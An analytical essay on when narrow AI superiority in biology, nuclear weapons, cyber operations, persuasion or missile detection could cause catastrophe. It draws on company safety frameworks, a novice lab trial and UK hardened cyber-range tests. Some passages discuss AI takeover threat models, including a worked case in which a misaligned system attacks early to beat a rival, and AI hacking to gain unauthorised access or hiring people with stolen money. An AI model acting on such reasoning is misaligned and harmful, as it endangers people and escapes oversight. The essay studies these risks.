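Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found it only modestly different from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far it could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also applies CB-1 to the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the level is no longer limited to the largest models.

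In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams that included specialists used the model to produce research reports on bacteriophages or rare earths within 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, or 120 hours if a working day lasts eight hours. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

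But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. It saved experts a great deal of reading and calculation but was much less useful for judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this kind of test will reveal in advance when a model reaches that threshold.

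Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has also changed, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

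The difference matters for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series as Mythos 5.2. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model that gives skilled teams significant help could arguably have reached CB-2 as Anthropic used to describe it, but under the newer wording it can remain below CB-2 as long as the team still needs its best experts.

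OpenAI defines its capability levels primarily by who the model could help, rather than by the type of weapon. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes its definition of "High" capability in biology as a model that could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. This is close to CB-1, because novices are much more likely to copy a known weapon than to invent one. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which is closer to CB-2. It also covers a model that could carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help.

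A model can reach CB-1 or "High" without anyone having shown a novice making a weapon with its help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that the companies added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that a novice could do this. When OpenAI first applied "High" to a product that July, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

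An ordinary user may also get less help than a model is able to give. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. The safeguards therefore also hinder many harmless researchers, although Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version.

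### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to test whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

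Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Beforehand, the researchers made assumptions about this number to decide how many participants they needed, and a separate group of experts and superforecasters predicted it.

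| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people succeeded, five with the internet alone and four with AI. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result is no evidence that AI made people worse and only weak evidence that it didn't help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

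After the trial, they combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it, although the probability that it helped is 85.5% under the model. The estimate for the core sequence of three tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas an advantage of 1.4 at each task would compound to almost 3.

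AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, a routine procedure that chatbots could explain step by step. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. AI helped least with assembling pieces of DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the last week, people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

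These figures describe the models of mid-2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced systems could do.

The trial also can't show what AI does for experts. A trained virologist can discard wrong answers and use the rest, while a novice may not notice them or know what to ask next. The participants' working conditions were also unlike a terrorist's. They got equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, which made their task easier, but they had only eight weeks and could not ask anybody for help, which made it harder.

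### Skilled users

Most of the biological misuse that Anthropic has reported involves people who already know the subject. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan bird flu experiments. Safety filters blocked the researcher from using the more capable models, so Claude mainly helped with study design and data analysis, and Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited.

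None of this proves that anyone was building a weapon. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic could not always tell weapons work from legitimate medical research, such as work on vaccines. Anthropic blocked the activity anyway. One of the projects had links to a military research institute, which is suspicious but also consistent with research on defence.

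Anthropic says that its newest models can give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology, and that its 2025 models could not. This is the company's judgement of its own products, and it may have reasons to exaggerate their capabilities. But it also has a reason not to, because the claim invites regulation and forces it to turn away paying customers.

Skilled users matter more to the worst outcomes than novices do. A novice who overcame every obstacle would probably make a known weapon, for which governments may have vaccines or treatments. An expert team might make a new one. But a state with such a team can already run a weapons programme without AI, as the Soviet Union did on a huge scale, so AI would help by speeding up the programme or reducing the number of specialists it needs.

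### Whether practical skill is still the bottleneck

Many biologists think the hard part of making a biological weapon is the practical lab work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experiments fail constantly, and researchers learn from experience how to tell what went wrong. This kind of skill is called tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down.

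Test results suggest that AI models have acquired some practical laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Leading experts scored an average of 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. The novices would have done much better by copying a good model's answers. If the way people use AI is what limits their results, a system that gave clearer instructions and checked their work could help them more, even with the same knowledge of biology.

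Still, a written test measures advice, and the trial shows that advice can fail to produce results. SecureBio and the think-tank RAND reviewed the trial's transcripts to find out why AI hadn't helped more. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, likewise said that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

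This finding is a reason to be less complacent. A better chatbot would have helped little if the participants had failed only because they were clumsy, but AI companies are good at fixing wrong advice, because they want their models to give correct answers to everyone. Repeating the trial with current models would show how often participants succeed now. If success remained near 5% even with good advice, the case that practical skill is the bottleneck would be much stronger.

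Automation could remove some of the need for skilled laboratory workers. Robots already carry out many routine laboratory procedures, and an AI system could in principle plan the experiments, instruct the robots and interpret the results. But robots cost money and need maintenance, and companies that run automated laboratories for others can check their customers' identities. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI system starting a biological weapons project by itself, buying the materials for one or carrying out the experiments unsupervised.

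Even with better advice from a chatbot, someone building a weapon still needs materials, and governments can make those harder to get. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism, and refuse the order. A 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues led to stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders. By November 2026 the United States had also imposed new rules on such orders, which biosecurity experts welcomed with some reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

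The number of people who try also affects the risk. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give that expertise to people who have only the motive.

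Suppose 1,000 people worldwide would try to build a biological weapon, each with a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.01. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, an uplift of 1.4, the expected number would rise only to 0.014. If AI made each person ten times as likely to succeed, it would rise to 0.1, and if the better odds also attracted ten times as many people, it would rise to 1. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why a modest average uplift can be tolerable for a rare crime while a large one might not be.

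The evidence suggests that production is still the main obstacle for novices, mainly because so few of them succeeded in the trial even with a laboratory and materials provided. That evidence is much weaker for 2026 models than for the models tested. Some people expect the obstacle to disappear soon. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September 2026 that a large-scale biological weapon incident was a real possibility within a year. There is no public evidence that anyone has come close to causing one with AI.

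### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge soon stopped being the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published information. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. An AI system that could do the same today would give little extra help, because people could already do it without AI.

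The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is obtaining the fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs, and separating it from the rest takes a large industrial plant because the two types are chemically almost identical. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted through a dangerous chemical process. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80% of its roughly $2 billion on the sites that produced these materials and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

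AI could help a government run such plants more efficiently or solve engineering problems sooner. But the government would still need the plants, which are hard to hide from satellites, intelligence agencies and international inspectors. A terrorist group could do without the plants only by stealing the material or getting it from a state. Its success would depend more on guards, locks and record-keeping for the material than on skill in physics.

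Testing is less of a barrier for the simplest nuclear designs. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without a full test of its design but tested the more complicated Nagasaki design first. A country that wants weapons small enough for missiles has stronger reasons to test, and other countries are likely to notice. Monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The United States has not done an explosive test since 1992 and relies on computer simulations instead, but it can check them against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. A newcomer would have no such data of its own, even with excellent AI.

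AI may affect nuclear danger more through hacking or by weakening deterrence than by helping anyone build a bomb. Biological weapons cause more concern because pathogens can reproduce. Someone who obtained a tiny amount of a pathogen could grow more, and an infectious disease would spread without further help. A country that wants a second nuclear bomb has to produce more material for it.

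## When superiority in one domain is enough for catastrophe

Being far ahead in one domain leads to catastrophe only if somebody can turn the lead into power or destruction before others copy it or find a defence. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but this lead did not let it rule the world. It had few bombs at first, aircraft had to carry them past enemy defences, and Soviet scientists copied the technology with help from spies.

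### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. He lists six abilities, including hacking and planning, that could help an AI system gain one. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, an ability counts as a "superpower" only if the system substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world in that area. A program that hacked better than any person would not qualify if the world's security experts and their AI tools could together match it.

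Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) disagreed about whether the atomic monopoly met Bostrom's standard. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

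Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that a small group would have to be very far ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, a team with a $1 billion budget would still have only a modest share of the world economy. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to steal the world's. He found a decisive advantage more realistic if one resource suddenly became far more important. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the value of AI research rose sharply.

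An attacker could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world, for example by killing half of humanity and then dying. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore proposes a lower threshold called a major strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

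An AI system could reach this threshold without being superhuman at everything. Sotala suggests that skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough. The skill required depends on the defences the system faces, so the same ability with pathogens is less dangerous in a world that can produce vaccines quickly. He also notes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal can start a world war.

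Competition might lead a misaligned system to attack before it was likely to win. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance in a year, but a rival system has a 95% chance of taking over before then. Waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance, so attacking now is better for its aims. The attack would probably fail, but even a failed attack could kill millions of people.

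### Unstoppable without being generally intelligent

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that an AI technology might be unstoppable without having general intelligence. They call a technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all wanted to.

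They compare such a technology to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, because it only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which is a problem in a single domain. The animal dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

Computer worms copy themselves in a similar way. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer, only 376 bytes long, infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At first, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, far too fast for people to respond. But Slammer was easy to stop afterwards, because restarting a computer removed it and Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before the outbreak.

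The comparison with a virus shows that narrow ability can defeat a much more capable opponent, but not how easily anyone could build something that would defeat humanity this way. Natural viruses evolved through countless trials on living hosts, while the designer of a new self-copying machine would have very little practice.

Critch and Krueger name two other abilities that might make AI prepotent. One is outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers combined at independent research and engineering, which covers too much of science and industry to be a narrow ability. The other is the social skill to make whole nations give up control of their resources. To show that this is possible in principle, they cite the influence of Hitler's words in bringing about the Holocaust. But Hitler also had a mass party, a private army and eventually a state, so his case shows that persuasion can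 help cause a catastrophe, but not that it can do so alone.

### What makes a domain dangerous

Superiority in a domain is more likely to be enough for a catastrophe if the domain has these features:

- Large headroom, so that a machine can be much better than the people who oppose it.
- Few physical bottlenecks, so that it can act without scarce materials, factories or slow experiments.
- Effects that scale, so that one success leads to many more at little extra cost.
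- Attack that is easier than defence.
- Slow detection or imitation, so that others cannot respond before the damage is done.

Scale and response time have to be considered together. If the harm doubles every d days, it grows from a to b in

d × log₂(b/a) days

A disease that starts with ten people and doubles every three days would infect ten million in about 60 days if nothing slowed it down, while an attack that harmed ten people a day would take more than 2,700 years to reach the same number. Researchers designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first Western authorisation of a fully tested vaccine didn't come until December, so better design alone would not have saved much time.

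If rivals quickly copy a powerful AI system, such as one that is good at hacking, the original owner is less likely to gain a decisive advantage. But more people then have the system, and one of them may use it to cause a catastrophe.

The table applies these conditions to six domains. The entries are rough judgements, especially where nobody has measured the headroom.

| Domain | Headroom | Physical bottlenecks | Effects that scale | Attack and defence | Detection and imitation |
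|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Large | None | None outside the game | Not applicable | Anyone can copy it |
| Protein structure prediction | Was large, now much smaller | Few for prediction, many for using it | Only through later research | Can help both | Results are widely available |
| Trading | Unknown | Few | Only until trades move prices | Exchanges and governments can shut a trader out | Very large profits are hard to hide |
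| Persuasion | At least modest | Has to reach people | Yes, through many conversations at once | Unclear | Private conversations are hard to monitor |
| Cyber operations | Probably large | Few, except for lasting physical damage | Yes | Probably favours attack for now | Detection varies, imitation takes months |
| Pathogen design | Unknown, possibly large | Many in production and testing | Yes, if the pathogen spreads | Favours attack | An outbreak may spread before anyone notices |

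Chess shows how little headroom matters by itself. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever as 2882 and the ratings of the best programs as above 3600. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game

Programs far outplay the best human, but this gives no one any power. With a rating gap of 718 points, the human would score about 1.6 points in 100 games. This figure is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

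Predicting a protein's shape has more practical value, since it can help researchers find medicines or help an attacker improve a toxin. But someone still has to make the substance and test it. Trading looks more dangerous because it produces money directly, but other people can change the rules. When readers of Bostrom's book discussed an AI trader that bought up much of the world's wealth, one predicted that governments would close the stock markets rather than allow it.

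Persuasion is harder to judge. AI systems have already changed people's political opinions and raised money for charity more effectively than skilled humans, but shifting an opinion by a few percentage points is very different from making a nation surrender its resources. Pathogens could do the most damage, but novices still struggle with the laboratory work even with AI. Cyber operations face few physical bottlenecks, their effects scale, and AI progress is best documented in this domain.

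### AI systems that break into networks

In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on hacking exercises that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. AISI reported that the model solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One called The Last Ones requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

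These networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's network. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

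On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. The models had to recover a scrambled administrator password that would give them control of the research network's Windows computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they received no guidance beyond this goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

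| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, because with a true success rate of 78% it would still win all twelve about 5% of the time. They also do not show that it hacks better than the best people, since a first-rate human team might succeed every time too. But a human team cannot attack a thousand networks at once, while the computing for a thousand runs would cost only $168,000 at the median cost per run.

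The test also gave the models several advantages. AISI switched off their safeguards and one of Windows' password protections. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond, and it used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, although they still had no passwords. The institute plans to correct the error in future versions.

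Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was equally cautious. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

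OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it, in September 2026. In the 2025 version of the framework, the level covers models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests a very similar ability, and the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the result supports OpenAI's rating. There is also real-world evidence. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

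Rivals catch up quickly in this domain. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's success, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models anyone can download trail private ones by four to five months on a set of 70 tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap is wider on the ranges, where AISI found that one downloadable model got only as far as a private model released almost seven months earlier. At this pace, no company is likely to keep a decisive lead for long, but criminals may soon have similar tools.

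An attacker who breaks into a computer system would still have to do much more to kill ten million people. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. To kill millions, an attacker would probably have to disable power, water and hospitals over a large area for weeks, and keep people from repairing them. Stealing the plans for a dangerous pathogen or misleading a government about a nuclear attack might do more harm, but either would depend on weapons the hacker does not have.

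### Finding submarines and missile launchers

An AI system that was good only at finding hidden missiles could make a nuclear-armed government much more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so countries hide some of their missiles on submarines or move them around on trucks. If the system could find all of a rival's missiles by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted messages, the government might believe that it could destroy them in a surprise attack.

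Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker can find and destroy each one with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all of them with probability p⁵⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

A fairly small improvement near the top of the scale could therefore turn a suicidal attack into a tempting one. Small arsenals are more vulnerable. Britain has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one at sea. Submarines in port are easy to locate, so an enemy might need to find only the one at sea.

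Finding the launchers is much harder than the example suggests. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missiles, but nobody could confirm that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Even after an AI system spots a launcher, one moving at 60 km/h could be 30 km away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight time arrived. Submarines are even harder to find, because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater. Better analysis can find faint signals in a recording, but not signals that no sensor picked up.

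The other side can also respond with decoys, quieter submarines or attacks on the sensors. The attacker would struggle to know whether its system worked against these countermeasures, since it could not test a full surprise attack in advance. Wrongly believing that the system worked could be as dangerous as having one that did.

Detection could also cause a war without anyone planning a surprise attack. A country that fears losing its missiles may decide to launch them at the first warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists automated systems that miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence as one way AI could cause unintended escalation. A moderately good detection system might be enough to cause such a war if the other side overestimated it.

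### Whether more intelligence makes better long-term plans

Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI could take over the world by outplanning people. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they distinguish short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as running a company for a decade. They expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, including hacking. But they argue that better information processing brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy because the world is too unpredictable.

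They argue that beyond some point an elaborate plan does no better than a simple rule, much as there is a limit to how well anyone can predict where a roulette ball will land. They also cite results from Swedish men's army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85 above, although the executives earned three times as much.

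The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI. They show that companies do not choose leaders by test scores alone, but they do not show what a leader with abilities far beyond the human range could achieve. The argument from unpredictability is stronger, though someone who is bad at planning a decade ahead can still do great damage in a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took less than a day. Barak and Edelman themselves set aside the use of AI to develop more lethal weapons.

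Another reason they give to expect short-term systems to stay ahead is that long-term systems are harder to train. If a system gets a reward only after H steps and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward with probability (1 − q)^H. With a 1% risk per step, it succeeds 37% of the time over 100 steps but only about 0.004% over 1,000, so it has few chances to learn what works on the longer task.

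A dead end is less of a problem for a system that can notice its mistake and go back. The Astra models repaired their own tools during the attack on Zero Energy, so one failed step did not end the run. But their goal was one that a computer could check within hours. The attack does not show that they could run a secret campaign for years, in which they might learn of a mistake only after it was too late to correct.

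Barak and Edelman's most useful point is that an AI system with long-term aims would have to beat people who have powerful short-term AI, not people working alone. A reader of their essay replied that the system would need to find only one strategy that gave it a large advantage, while a sceptic has to show that no such strategy exists. That is true, but it doesn't make any particular strategy likely to work.

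### Power, intelligence and access

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about AI risk pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable system and its effects on society. People decide where to use the system and what to let it control, so many limits on its power lie outside it, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

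The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related objection to Bostrom, who had argued that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no control over the mouse's life, and the same might be true of a supercomputer and a person.

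One answer to Davis is that people became powerful by accumulating knowledge over generations, and today's AI models learn from the written record of that knowledge before anyone uses them. But knowledge does not give a system access to a laboratory or an army. Chess programs are the clearest case in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor, because no amount of skill at chess will give them power outside the game.

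Hacking is the clearest case against Narayanan and Kapoor, because it means gaining access that nobody granted. On Zero Energy, the models started without any passwords and gained control of the research network. If the external limit on a system is a login screen, a system that is good enough at hacking can remove that limit without improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that society should not rely on login screens alone, and that paper records, manual controls and human approval would still limit the system.

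People may also give a system power voluntarily. Sotala suggests that owners might release an AI system to make money, for ethical reasons, or because they trust it too much. They might also keep it officially confined but still obey it. If an AI adviser had never been wrong, an employee who rejected its advice would risk their job. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the decision to use AI matters, but competition could lead people to make that decision badly.

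### Defenders with the same tools

Any company that can rent an AI model to attack networks could also rent one to protect its own. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Barak and Edelman expect AI to help people write software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws, which would also help against human hackers.

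Suppose a network has 100 weaknesses, any of which would let an attacker in. The attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of whether the defender has found it. If the defender's AI fixes 95% of them, the attacker still has about a 92% chance of finding a way in. That chance falls to 39% if the defender fixes 99%, and to 5% at 99.9%. The same tool can therefore give attackers an advantage, but they lose most of it once the defender has fixed almost every weakness.

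Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, who do not mind if their victim's computers stop working. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, told ITPro in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that organisations cannot use AI as freely as attackers because a mistaken automatic change could break their systems. He expects attacks to grow and thinks AI defence might struggle to keep up.

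The NCSC is planning a national "Cyber Shield" to reduce this disadvantage. AI systems would first look for weaknesses across government and essential services, and later fix them automatically, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. That will take years, but much of the necessary protection already exists. After Zero Energy, Haigh gave mostly familiar advice, such as keeping tested backups and disconnecting old systems that nobody can repair.

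Software defenders may gain the advantage over time. A fix can protect every copy of a program within days, and developers can use the best models to check new software before they release it. The most dangerous period is probably after a new model arrives and before developers fix the flaws it can find. That period is much longer in biology, because people's immune systems cannot be updated remotely as software can.

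### Whether "narrow" still describes the danger

The models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose language models, not specialist hacking programs, and they can also write persuasive messages, analyse biological data and trade shares. Each ability is still narrow by itself, but a plan that requires several abilities can now use one system for all of them.

A system that is moderately good at everything may be more dangerous than one that is perfect at hacking and useless at the rest. Suppose a plan needs four steps to succeed, and each has a 50% chance. The plan works about 6% of the time. Perfecting one step raises this to 12.5%, while raising every step to 75% gives about 32%.

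Today's models also have uneven abilities, so the weakest step still limits what they can do. If that step has no chance of success, improving the others changes nothing. But a person can often supply the missing step. A criminal who knows which hospital to attack does not need a model with good strategic judgement, and a chemist with a laboratory does not need one that can operate a robot. An AI system with strong hacking skills could also steal money to hire people to do what it cannot.

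This makes it harder to judge a model by testing one ability at a time. A model might fall short of the danger level in each of hacking, biology and persuasion and still enable someone to combine the three. Even in cyber operations, AISI tested what the Astra models could do alone and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.
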